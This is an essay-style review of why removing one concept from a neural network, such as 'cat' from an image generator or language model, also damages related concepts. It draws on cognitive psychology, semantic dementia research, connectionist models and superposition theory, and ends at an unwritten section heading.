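Suppose that concepts are regions around prototypes and that size is the only dimension, with cats at 2, lynxes at 4 and tigers at 9. The borders lie halfway between neighboring prototypes, at 3 and 6.5. Deleting the cat prototype removes the border at 3, so the lynx region expands to include everything below 6.5. Lynxes are still classified as lynxes, but now cats are too. If the developer instead erased the region below 3, typical lynxes would be unaffected, and only unusually small ones near a blurred border would be at risk. Deleting the size dimension itself,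 which is closer to what projection does, would make all three animals indistinguishable.

The damage that Amara and colleagues measured in image generators fits the feature model better than the region model. Removing "cat" made images of lynxes worse, even though a prompt for a lynx presumably calls for a typical lynx, which deleting a neighboring prototype should not affect. The exemplar model gives a reason why weakly learned neighbors might be damaged more, but it would not explain why removing a dog breed damages the concept of an oboe, because dogs are too unlike oboes to provide much evidence about them.

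Removing "lock" damaged "key", which is linked to "lock" mainly by co-occurrence. None of the three models easily explains this damage. Hampton suspected a similar effect in the 1998 analysis. "Fever" received higher typicality ratings as a disease than people's yes-or-no answers would predict, perhaps because fever accompanies diseases without being one.

### The case for sharp boundaries

The best-known objection to the graded view is based on odd and even numbers. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people were as willing to rate the typicality of odd numbers as that of fruit. People also call 400 a better even number than 798. But every whole number is either odd or even, and neither property comes in degrees. If people give graded ratings even for categories with exact definitions, those ratings cannot show that a category has no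 exact definition.

Hampton accepts this point about the ratings. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, he notes that people asked for good examples will use whatever distinguishes the items, including how familiar or simple they are. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but not because it is more similar to other names. Hampton argues instead from the link between typicality and disagreement about membership. People change their minds about whether bookends are furniture, but not about whether a number is odd. He also excludes from the theory any concept with an explicit definition, such as "prime number". This is a reasonable reply, but it means giving up the claim that all concepts are graded.

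In 1997, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made the related objection that typicality and membership must reflect different psychological processes, because robins and penguins are equally birds but not equally typical birds. Hampton uses a piano to show that this doesn't follow. Two notes near the top of the keyboard are both clearly high even though one is higher, and both judgments depend on pitch. In the threshold model, membership and typicality both depend on similarity in the same way.

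Other critics hold that people classify things by what explains their features. A doctor, for example, chooses the diagnosis that best explains the symptoms, not the disease that looks most like the patient's condition. On this theory-based view, which Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin set out in 1985, people often see things as similar because they have classified them together, rather than the other way around.

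Lance Rips supported this view in 1989 with experiments in which people's judgments of what something resembled differed from their judgments of what it was. In one, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza. Sixty-nine percent judged it more similar to a quarter, but 63 percent of another group said it was a pizza. In another, people considered a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird.

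The threshold model can explain the pizza case, because quarters vary so little that an object must be very similar to the prototype to count as a quarter. The creature is harder to explain. Hampton objects that each participant answered all the questions about it and may have felt obliged to give different answers, but he accepts that such stories may break the usual link between similarity and membership.

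Psychological essentialism goes further, claiming that people believe some things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are, even when they don't know what it is. Most people cannot say what makes something gold, but they assume that a chemist could. In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton reviews evidence that people defer to experts in this way, though not consistently. When Nick Braisby told people that a food such as salmon had been genetically modified, their answers on whether it was still salmon followed biologists' opinions about 75 percent of the time (50 percent would mean the opinions had no effect). The figure fell to 63 percent when the added genes came from a very different kind of organism. Other shoppers' opinions also had some influence, with answers following them about 60 percent of the time.

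Appearance can also outweigh origin. In another of Hampton's experiments, people read about an animal born to two zebras. After eating an experimental diet, it looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the people said it was really a zebra.

How sharp a concept seems may also depend on its type. Zachary Estes found that people were more likely to describe something as a partial member of an artifact category, such as furniture or ships, than of a biological one. Malt observed that natural kinds seem to have something like a core, whereas artifact categories overlap. A television, for instance, could be furniture or an electrical appliance.

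Some philosophers think that things outside the mind set a concept's boundaries. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid that people call water looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical makeup. The people there think just as we do, but their word refers to something else. On this view, the meaning of "water" depends on what the liquid is, and a person's blurred idea of it may just be incomplete. A more radical position is that even "tall" has an exact cutoff that nobody knows. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls that position controversial because it assumes there is always a fact about whether someone is tall.

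Jerry Fodor objected that prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. People can understand endlessly many new phrases, and he argued that this is possible only if the meaning of a phrase depends entirely on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. A typical pet is warm and furry, and a typical fish lives in the sea, but a typical pet fish is neither furry nor at sea. Fodor concluded that concepts are atoms, mental symbols with no internal structure, rather than prototypes. He accepted that people also have prototypes associated with those symbols.

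Hampton replies that people often do not combine concepts logically. In one study, only 60 percent of participants counted mushrooms as vegetables and none counted them as fruit, yet all of them put mushrooms in the category "fruits or vegetables". People are also more willing to accept that all sofas have backrests than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do, even though the first statement implies the second. We would expect these mistakes if people combine prototypes. They are also consistent with Fodor's view, since people could have atomic concepts and fall back on prototypes when they reason carelessly. The two positions can also be combined. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) discusses a model in which concepts are atoms linked to several kinds of structure, which could include prototypes.

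### What each view implies for removal

If concepts are graded, a request to remove "cat" is incomplete until somebody chooses a threshold for what counts as a cat. A low threshold would also remove kittens, wildcats and perhaps some lynxes, while a high one would leave some unusual cats in the model. Égré points out that the threshold in a machine classifier depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the same is true when removing a concept. For knowledge about biological weapons, a developer might accept losing some harmless material to make sure nothing dangerous remains. For a copyrighted character, it would make sense to remove as little as possible. Two developers could therefore damage a model's knowledge of kittens to different degrees without either making a technical error.

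Removing a concept cleanly depends on whether its parts are separate from those of other concepts. A sharp boundary settles which things belong to the concept, but it doesn't make the parts separate. Under the classical view, definitions share parts. "Grandmother" and "aunt" both contain "female", so deleting that part to remove one would damage the other. Odd and even are sharply divided, since no number is both, but a network that lost the idea of divisibility by two would lose both concepts.

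A biologist could give a developer an exact rule, based on ancestry, for which animals are cats, but a neural network may not have learned the same boundary. An image generator has to produce appearances, so a picture of a zebra that looks just like a horse is effectively a picture of a horse. Ancestry matters more in a language model, which has to answer questions about it, but even there the learned boundary may not match the biological rule.

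Fodor's atomism comes closest to allowing clean removal. If a network had a separate symbol for "cat", a developer could delete it and leave "lynx" untouched. But the network would still have its knowledge of whiskers, claws and meowing, so a prompt for a small pet that chases mice might still produce a cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove that knowledge too, and much of it also applies to lynxes.

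## The view that similar concepts share the same units

Connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple connected units, offers an alternative to Fodor's separate symbols. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network can represent concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts.

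A network of the second kind stores its knowledge in the connections between units. To learn a new pattern, it slightly adjusts many connections so that part of the pattern can bring back the rest. Each connection helps store many patterns, so no pattern has a separate location of its own.

### Learning that chimpanzees like onions

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like onions too. Hinton and colleagues use this example to explain how distributed networks generalize. The network learns the fact by changing the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the same change affects what the network predicts about gorillas. In a local representation, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections would not change the gorilla unit's connections, and the network would need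 an extra mechanism to generalize.

Later training can narrow or strengthen this generalization. Suppose that part of the pattern is the same for all apes and the rest distinguishes one ape from another. At first, the network links onions to both parts. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link from the common part, and liking onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. If it instead learns that they like onions, the link from the common part grows stronger.

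Dissimilar concepts are mostly unaffected. Some of the many small changes push the output for an unrelated pattern up and others push it down, so they largely cancel out. Researchers could protect even similar concepts by giving them patterns that don't overlap at all, but the network would then stop generalizing between them. When changing one concept harms another, Hinton and colleagues call the effect interference, but it comes from the same process as generalization. If a network has generalized from cats to lynxes, removing "cat" is likely to affect its output about lynxes too.

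In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case that they called catastrophic interference. They trained a network on sums that included the number 1, and then only on sums that included the number 2. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to answer the first, because both sets depended on the same connections and nothing in the new training preserved the old answers. Unlearning by fine-tuning carries the same risk, although training on a retain set reduces it.

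### An example with eight units

In a hypothetical network, eight units connect to one output, "has four legs". Each connection has a strength of 0.25, and the output switches on when the active units contribute a total of at least 0.5. A developer removes "cat" by cutting the connections from the four units that cats activate.

| Animal | Active units | Total before the cut | Total after the cut |
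|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lynx | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Horse | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The lynx shares three of its four units with the cat, so it loses 75 percent of its total and its output switches off. The horse shares only one and loses 25 percent, so its output stays on. The damage is smaller for less similar concepts, as in a ripple curve. It is also symmetric, since the cat would lose 75 percent if "lynx" were removed. Overlap alone therefore doesn't explain why damage in NetFive was sometimes greater in one direction than in the other.

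A developer can sometimes remove a concept without damaging others that share its units. Instead of cutting four connections, the developer could change only the connection from unit 1, from 0.25 to −0.75. The cat's total would fall to zero without changing the totals for the lynx or the horse. But a fox that used units 1, 6, 7 and 8 would also fall from 1 to zero, even though it shares only one unit with the cat. The developer could miss this damage by checking only the lynx and the horse.

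### What people with semantic dementia lose first

Some of the evidence for shared units comes from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue toward the front of both temporal lobes. People with this disease gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects, while their perception, grammar and memory for recent events remain largely intact. Elizabeth Warrington described three probable cases in 1975, and all three patients lost the more specific features of a meaning before the more general ones (Silveri, 2025, *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*).

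One later patient, shown the same picture of an elephant four times over a year and a half, called it "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal". Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*. They collected drawings from 19 patients who heard only the name of each thing. One patient's drawings of a horse lost the mane within a year and the tail within two, by which time they resembled the same patient's drawings of a cat. Another patient drew a duck with four legs. The study is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as a measurement, because different patients drew different animals and the study mainly describes the drawings instead of scoring them.

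According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, patients also do better with familiar things and with typical members and features of a category. For example, they may still know that a camel has a mouth when they no longer know that it has a hump.

The disease also changes how people form new categories. In *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014) taught seven patients and 12 healthy people to sort abstract designs into two groups. The groups had a family-resemblance structure, so no single feature, such as the background color, was enough to sort every design correctly. The patients and the healthy people both averaged 67 percent correct, but the patients relied on single features instead of combining them.

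### The hub-and-spoke model

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004), Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues built a network to explain why knowledge breaks down in this order. Some of its units stand for visual features, such as being round. Others stand for names and for verbal descriptions, such as "can fly". These groups, the spokes, have no direct connections to one another, so every signal between them passes through a central group of units, the hub. The researchers locate the brain's hub in the front part of the temporal lobes.

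They trained the network on 48 invented objects in six categories: birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. To make the objects realistic, they first studied which features people list and draw for real things. For example, animals share more features with one another than artifacts do.

A training trial might begin with the visual features of a swan. Activity flows from the visual units to the hub, then to the verbal units, and back over several steps. The learning algorithm then compares the result with the swan's correct name, description and appearance, and slightly adjusts the connections. After 400 rounds of training, the network could start with a picture, a name or a description and fill in the rest.

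The hub's patterns are learned rather than chosen by the researchers. Objects with similar features produce similar signals in the hub and similar changes to its connections, so they end up with similar patterns. Each pattern is an attractor, a stable state that the network settles into from nearby states.

To simulate the disease, Rogers and colleagues deleted randomly chosen connections from the network, 100 times at each of five levels of damage. They compared the network with 15 patients who named 48 line drawings in a total of 57 sessions, many of them spread over several years. They divided the sessions into four groups by accuracy and matched each group to the level of damage at which the network was about as accurate. These levels were 10, 20, 25 and 35 percent of connections deleted.

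This procedure guarantees similar overall accuracy, so the test is whether the network and the patients made similar kinds of mistakes. As the damage got worse, both failed more often to give any name. Both also gave wrong names from the right domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, more often at first and then less often. Neither the network nor the patients often confused animals with artifacts.

In the model, these mistakes happen because the network produces the name "zebra" only when the hub's pattern is very close to the zebra's, but produces features common to most animals from a wide range of patterns. Moderate damage can make the hub settle into the horse's pattern instead. Severe damage merges the animals' patterns into one general state, from which the network can produce "animal" but not the name of a particular animal.

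Two patients with severe impairments also took a matching test. For each of 80 words, they chose between the correct picture and a wrong one. When the word was "duck", the wrong picture could be a penguin, a goat or a trumpet. The patients did worst when the wrong picture showed something closely related to the word and best when it showed something unrelated. The network showed the same pattern with 20 percent of its connections deleted. So whether a patient seems to understand a word can depend on the alternatives in the test.

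Fruit was an exception to the rule that general knowledge lasts longest. In the model, the hub's patterns for fruits are closer to those for artifacts than to those for animals, partly because fruits look more like simple objects. Rogers and colleagues therefore predicted that patients would lose the general fact that fruits are living things before they lost the ability to tell fruits from animals. The most impaired patients did no better than chance when they sorted pictures of fruit as living or man-made, but made no mistakes when the choices were land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. The evidence from sorting words was less clear. If the model is right, the knowledge that survives damage depends on which concepts are similar inside the network, and those groupings may not match dictionary categories.

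The original model is less suited to pairs such as knife and butter, which occur together but share few properties. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) extended the model by also training the network to predict upcoming words. The extended model's hub represents both co-occurrence and shared properties in one space. If image generators do something similar, "lock" and "key" could share units, which might explain why removing one damaged the other.

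### Patients who lose living things

Brain damage can affect one category of concepts much more than another, which is surprising if all concepts share one system. In 1984, Warrington and Tim Shallice described four such patients, all of whom had survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. They had great difficulty identifying living things such as ducks and spiders, but less with objects such as umbrellas and wheelbarrows. Other patients, including two who had had strokes, showed the opposite pattern.

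Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton concluded that evolution has produced separate systems for different domains of knowledge. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* explains that Warrington and Shallice instead suggested a division by type of information. On their account, people distinguish living things mainly by sensory details such as color and texture, and artifacts mainly by what they are for. Either division would limit how far damage spreads between domains, but it would not protect the concept "lynx" when a developer removes "cat", because both animals would be on the same side.

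*Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) argued that a single system could produce both general and category-specific losses. The study compared seven people with semantic dementia and seven who had had herpes encephalitis. Both diseases damage the front of the temporal lobes, and the two groups scored similarly on a word comprehension test (86 and 90 percent). On a naming test that matched animals and artifacts for familiarity, the encephalitis patients named 61 percent of the animals and 83 percent of the artifacts. The four people with semantic dementia who took this test named 45 percent of the animals and 40 percent of the artifacts.

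The researchers then damaged a version of the hub model in two ways. Deleting connections, which they called "dimming", weakened the signals and impaired the model's performance on animals and artifacts about equally. Adding random noise to the connection strengths left the signals strong but distorted them, and this impaired performance on animals more. Their explanation is that the hub's patterns for different animals are closer together than its patterns for different artifacts, so a small distortion can turn one animal's pattern into another's. When signals are weak but not distorted, this closeness can help, because the features animals share still bring the hub close to the right pattern.

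If crowding causes the problem, the difference between animals and artifacts should shrink when the artifacts are also very similar to one another. The researchers tested this by asking for specific names, such as "kingfisher" and "Rolls-Royce". The encephalitis patients named 28 percent of the animals and 34 percent of the artifacts, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only seven patients and 28 pictures, the test could have missed a modest difference, and low scores leave less room for a difference to appear. But the best-scoring patient named half of each type, so very low scores don't explain the lack of a difference in every patient.

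A later replication found that the effect of "dimming" depends on the training data. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, trained hub models on two sets of invented objects with broadly similar structures. They reproduced both results with the first set. With the second, which followed the original hub model's recipe, deleting connections harmed artifacts more than animals. Noise harmed animals more with both sets, but the difference was smaller with the second. The side effects of unlearning methods may also depend on how a model's training data arranged its concepts.

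Other researchers have also explained category-specific losses without giving each category its own store. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen produced such losses in a network that grouped features by type but not by category. Chen (2019), in *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment*, proposes a compromise in which regions with different connections come to matter more for different categories, while the most central regions serve all of them. *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports both category-specific and general impairments in the same brain, depending on which region the researchers stimulated, which supports the idea that location matters.

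Taken together, these results leave room for some specialization between broad domains. They do not show that closely related concepts have separate units.

### From brain damage to deliberate removal

Semantic dementia affects knowledge of all kinds, so it cannot show whether removing "cat" damages "lynx" more than "horse", but it can show which parts of a concept survive when a shared system deteriorates. The simulated lesions are only a rough guide to the disease because they delete connections at random, whereas degenerative diseases, as Silveri explains, spread through particular networks in the brain.

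Brains also recover and compensate after damage, whereas researchers usually test an unlearned model without training it further. The encephalitis patients in the 2007 study took their tests at least 18 months after leaving the hospital, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may have shaped the results. The same group later attributed the difference between the two diseases to damage in different pathways, combined with relearning.

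The simulations are also limited as evidence about the brain. A unit in the hub model does not correspond to a neuron, and the researchers built the similarities between objects into the training data. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* notes that some neuroscientists doubt the brain has a central hub. But similar concepts could share units without a hub, because the patterns for those concepts could overlap across several regions.

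On this view, deliberately removing a concept should first erase fine distinctions among the concepts whose internal activations are most similar to its own. Removing "cat" should shift the network's activations for a lynx more than those for a horse. A small shift would be enough to lose what distinguishes lynxes from similar animals, but it would take a much larger one to lose what most animals have in common. A damaged image generator should therefore draw a lynx without ear tufts, or something more like a bobcat, before it fails to draw a furry animal with four legs.

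The theory that concepts are sets of features predicts nearly the opposite, that the lynx should lose its whiskers and keep its ear tufts. The EraseBench scores do not show which prediction is right, because they measure whether a picture passes as a lynx, not which features are missing. Researchers could test the predictions by scoring shared and distinctive features separately. For language models, they could vary the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, as in the test with the duck. A model that had lost distinctive features would still tell a lynx from a trumpet but would start to confuse it with a bobcat.

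## The view that separate features are packed into too few dimensions

In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of two features can overlap even when their concepts have nothing in common. "Cat" and "lynx" might each have a separate feature, and removing one would damage the other only because their directions overlap.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which Hinton and colleagues studied. Hinton and colleagues held that overlap between similar concepts lets a network generalize, whereas researchers usually describe overlap in superposition as an unwanted side effect of storing more features.

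The idea was meant to explain why many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data store more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys the theory and experiments that followed.

### Feature directions and interference

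The theory treats a representation *h* as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d*w*_d

Here *d* is the number of features, *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* (zero if it is absent), and *w*ᵢ is its direction, a vector of length one. The representation has only *m* numbers. At most *m* directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if *d* is greater than *m*, some must overlap.

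The simplest way to read feature *b* is to take the dot product of *h* with *w*_b:

*w*_b·*h* = *f*_b + the sum of (*w*_b·*w*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ over all other features *j*

The dot product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The readout for a feature is therefore its own value plus interference, which is the sum of each other feature's value times the cosine between the two directions. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "lynx" have a cosine of 0.6, and a picture shows only a cat, with a value of 1, then the readout for "lynx" is 0.6 although there is no lynx.

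Two concepts can share units without having overlapping directions. In a network with two units, "cat" could be the pattern (1, 1) and "castle" the pattern (1, −1). Both concepts use both units, but their directions are perpendicular. Switching off either unit would damage both concepts, while projecting out the "cat" direction would leave "castle" unchanged.

Superposition works best when features are sparse, or absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension, with one pointing up and the other down, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The network recovers the first feature when *h* is positive and the second when *h* is negative, using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, with a value of 1, both are present in only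 0.25 percent, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 5 percent.

### What projection takes away

Let *a* be the direction of the target concept, *b* the direction of another concept, and *c* the cosine of the angle between them. Projection replaces *h* with *h* − (*a*·*h*)*a*. If only the second concept is present, *h* = *f*_b*b*, and its component along *a* is *cf*_b. Projection therefore leaves *f*_b(*b* − *ca*). The readout along *b* is now

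*f*_b(*b*·*b* − *c* *a*·*b*) = *f*_b(1 − *c*²)

The readout falls by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine, so the loss is 36 percent at a cosine of 0.6 and 1 percent at 0.1. A negative cosine does as much damage as a positive one of the same size. At −1, as with the two features that point up and down, removing one deletes the other completely.

A developer could instead subtract only the amount of the target that is present. Suppose a picture shows a cat and a lynx, both with a value of 1, and the cosine between their directions is again 0.6. The component along the "cat" direction is 1.6, because the lynx contributes 0.6. Projection subtracts all 1.6, which lowers the "lynx" readout from 1.6 to 0.64. Subtracting exactly one unit of "cat" removes only the cat's interference from the "lynx" readout, which falls to the correct value of 1.

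The same overlap can therefore damage related concepts a lot or not at all, depending on how the target concept is removed. Subtracting the right amount requires knowing how much of the target is present, but a measurement along its direction also picks up overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to provide a better estimate, if its latents match the network's features.

The formula also assumes that later layers read each feature along its own direction. They could instead read "lynx" along a direction perpendicular to "cat", and then projecting out "cat" would not affect the readout. A newly trained probe can find such a direction after the edit. At a cosine of 0.6, projection leaves the lynx's vector at 80 percent of its original length, and the probe can compensate by rescaling. Tests that train new probes to check whether an edit was surgical may therefore miss damage to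 the network's own later layers, which still read along the old direction.

Small losses add up when a developer removes many concepts. Projecting out 25 mutually perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.1 to "chair", would reduce the readout for "chair" by 25 percent. This might help explain why furniture concepts were damaged when Bui and colleagues removed all 25 NetFive concepts together. But they used fine-tuning rather than projection, so the formula is only an analogy.

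### How much overlap crowding requires

For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

sum of (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j* ≥ *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*

The proof uses the *d*-by-*d* matrix of all the dot products. Every entry on its diagonal is 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* of them can be nonzero, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The sum of all the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when *m* eigenvalues equal *d*/*m*, so it is at least *d*²/*m*. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves the bound.

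With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps must sum to at least 1,000 × 900/100 = 9,000. The sum counts each pair twice, so it has 999,000 terms, and the average squared overlap is at least 0.9 percent. If the network reached this minimum, projecting out one feature would reduce the readouts of the others by about 0.9 percent on average.

Adding features hardly changes this, because the minimum average, (*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1)), stays below 1/*m* however large *d* becomes. The networks that Avitan and colleagues edited had between 768 and 5,376 dimensions, so crowding alone would require an average loss of no more than 0.13 percent in the smallest and 0.02 percent in the largest. If networks spread overlap evenly, removing "cat" would damage every other concept very slightly. In the EraseBench experiments, removing "cat" badly damaged "lynx" but did not affect "house".

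However, the bound limits only the total, and a network can reach the same total in different ways. Suppose the 1,000 features form ten groups of 100, and each group has ten dimensions to itself. The minimum within each group is 100 × 90/10 = 900, so the total is still 9,000, but the average squared overlap is 9.1 percent within a group and zero between groups. In the extreme case, each dimension holds ten features that point in the same direction. The total is again 9,000, but removing one feature deletes nine others and leaves the remaining 990 unchanged.

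Features can also overlap more than necessary. Shi and colleagues describe models that had enough dimensions for every feature, but random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training kept them there.

Crowding is therefore compatible with large damage to related concepts, but doesn't explain it by itself. The explanation also needs a reason why related concepts overlap more than unrelated ones.

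### Which features end up overlapping

To study how training arranges features, Elhage and colleagues built networks whose features they chose. Each network is trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list, using the same directions for both steps and a ReLU at the end. Training penalizes squared errors, with a larger penalty for more important features.

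In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When features were present most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

By the projection formula, removing one feature from a regular pentagon would take about 10 percent from each of the two adjacent features and 65 percent from each of the two on the far side, which point in nearly the opposite direction. The features in this experiment were independent, so meaning had no bearing on which ones pointed in nearly opposite directions.

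The arrangement changed when some features always or never occurred together. The table combines results from Elhage and colleagues with what the formula implies for removal.

| How A and B occur in the data | Arrangement | Effect on B of projecting out A |
|---|---|---|
| Together, with enough room | Perpendicular | None |
| Together, with less room | Side by side | Partial loss |
| Together, with room for only one | Merged into one direction | Total loss |
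| Never together, sharing a dimension | Opposite | Total loss |

When features are packed into too few dimensions, removing one can damage unrelated concepts more than related ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together. Within each set, the directions were almost perpendicular, so nearly all the overlap was between the sets. They compare the sets to parts of animals (fur, ears, eyes) and parts of buildings (corners, windows, doors). In a network arranged like this, removing "fur" would damage something like "windows" rather than "ears".

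It is unclear which row applies to "cat" and "lynx". Few photographs show both animals, which suggests opposite directions, but few show a cat and a castle either, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the lynx, rather than the castle, would be opposite the cat. In text, the two animals probably appear together more often than by chance, which suggests perpendicular or neighboring directions.

Researchers could test whether the "cat" and "lynx" directions are similar or opposite by strengthening "cat" instead of removing it. The readout for "lynx" should rise if the directions are similar and fall if they are opposite. A removal method that subtracts the "cat" component only when it is positive would spare a feature in the opposite direction, because that feature makes the component negative.

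### When related words support each other

More realistic data produces more local overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. With only 200 dimensions, the directions clustered by meaning, into groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

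The penalty favors clusters because they need smaller weights. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length one makes the sum of the squared weights about 10,000. A network that stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence in 200 dimensions can have a sum of 200. It can use the presence of some words to help reconstruct others.

Interference can therefore be useful. When "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same passage, the overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions nearly cancel out, so the network doesn't wrongly add "Christmas".

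The clearest example is "Beatles", a word too rare to get a nearly independent direction. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when given it alone. In real passages, which also contained words such as the band members' surnames, its reconstruction explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained the word.

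Even precise subtraction can therefore damage related concepts. In the cat and lynx example, subtracting exactly one unit of "cat" lowered the "lynx" readout from 1.6 to 1 by removing interference. That is an improvement if the interference was noise. But if later layers respond to "lynx" only when its readout is above 1.2, they will no longer respond to it. Similarly, removing one band member's surname should make "Beatles" harder to reconstruct, even if the edit leaves the contribution of "Beatles" itself intact.

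On this view, rare concepts would be the most vulnerable because they depend most on related ones. This fits the fragility of concepts that image generators draw poorly, but only when the removed concept is related to them.

Prieto and colleagues also found that clusters disappear when there are enough dimensions. As they added dimensions, the directions for the months of the year became nearly perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped. If large networks behave the same way, widening them should reduce the damage from overlap, at different rates for different groups of concepts.

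These results come from very simple networks. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Prieto and colleagues say that their model does not capture the full richness of a language model's representations. In both studies, the researchers also chose the features in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model or image generator, and some concepts, such as the days of the week, may not have a single direction each.

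### Overlap in trained language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured overlap in 11 language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. They were trying to explain why models break down after dozens or hundreds of edits to individual facts. The editing methods they studied treat a layer's weights as a memory that turns an input vector (a key) into an output vector (a value). If an edit changes the value for fact *i* by an amount *δ*, it also changes the value for fact *j* by *p*(*i*, *j*)*δ*, where

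*p*(*i*, *j*) = (*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ)/(*k*ᵢ·*k*ᵢ)

and the *k*'s are the keys, rescaled so that they vary equally in all directions. When *p* is 0, fact *j* is safe. When *p* is 1, it changes by the full amount.

Hu and colleagues calculated *p* for every pair among 128 facts. In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Overlap was therefore concentrated in a few pairs, as it must be for damage to stay local. In larger models, more of the values were close to zero.

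The strongest overlaps seemed to connect related items. In the first layer of four models, *p* was above 0.95 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a very high value. But the names in each pair end in the same characters ("kovsky" and ".1"), and a model's first layer has done little processing of the text, so the overlap may partly reflect spelling rather than meaning.

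Unlike a squared cosine, *p* can differ between the two directions. If fact *j*'s key is twice as long as fact *i*'s, then *p*(*i*, *j*) is four times *p*(*j*, *i*). Differences in representation length might therefore contribute to asymmetric damage like that in NetFive, although none of these studies tested this for image generators.

When directions overlap, changing one concept can also affect another with an unrelated meaning. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of directions whose descriptions had little in common in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They pushed each model's activations along one direction and measured whether its next-word predictions moved toward words associated with the other. The predictions did, and the shift was larger when the cosine between the directions was higher. This remained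 true after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

This is good evidence that strengthening one feature can also strengthen others that overlap with it, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage removal would do. Adding one unit of *a* raises the readout along *b* by the cosine between them, while projecting out *a* reduces the readout of *b* by a fraction equal to the cosine squared. At a cosine of 0.1, the rise is 0.1 units and the reduction is only 1 percent. An overlap that is easy to detect by strengthening a feature may therefore do little harm when a developer projects that feature out.

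Another result from the same study is harder to explain by overlap alone. When Gong and colleagues pushed activations in directions calculated from the words that most strongly activated each feature, the effects were about ten times larger but no longer depended much on the cosine between the autoencoder's directions. They suggest that these new directions are not tied to the overlaps the autoencoder measured, and that the autoencoder's features are partly arbitrary. Whatever the reason, a small cosine between two latents is not enough to show that changing one concept will leave the other unchanged.

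## The view that correlated concepts cannot be fully separated

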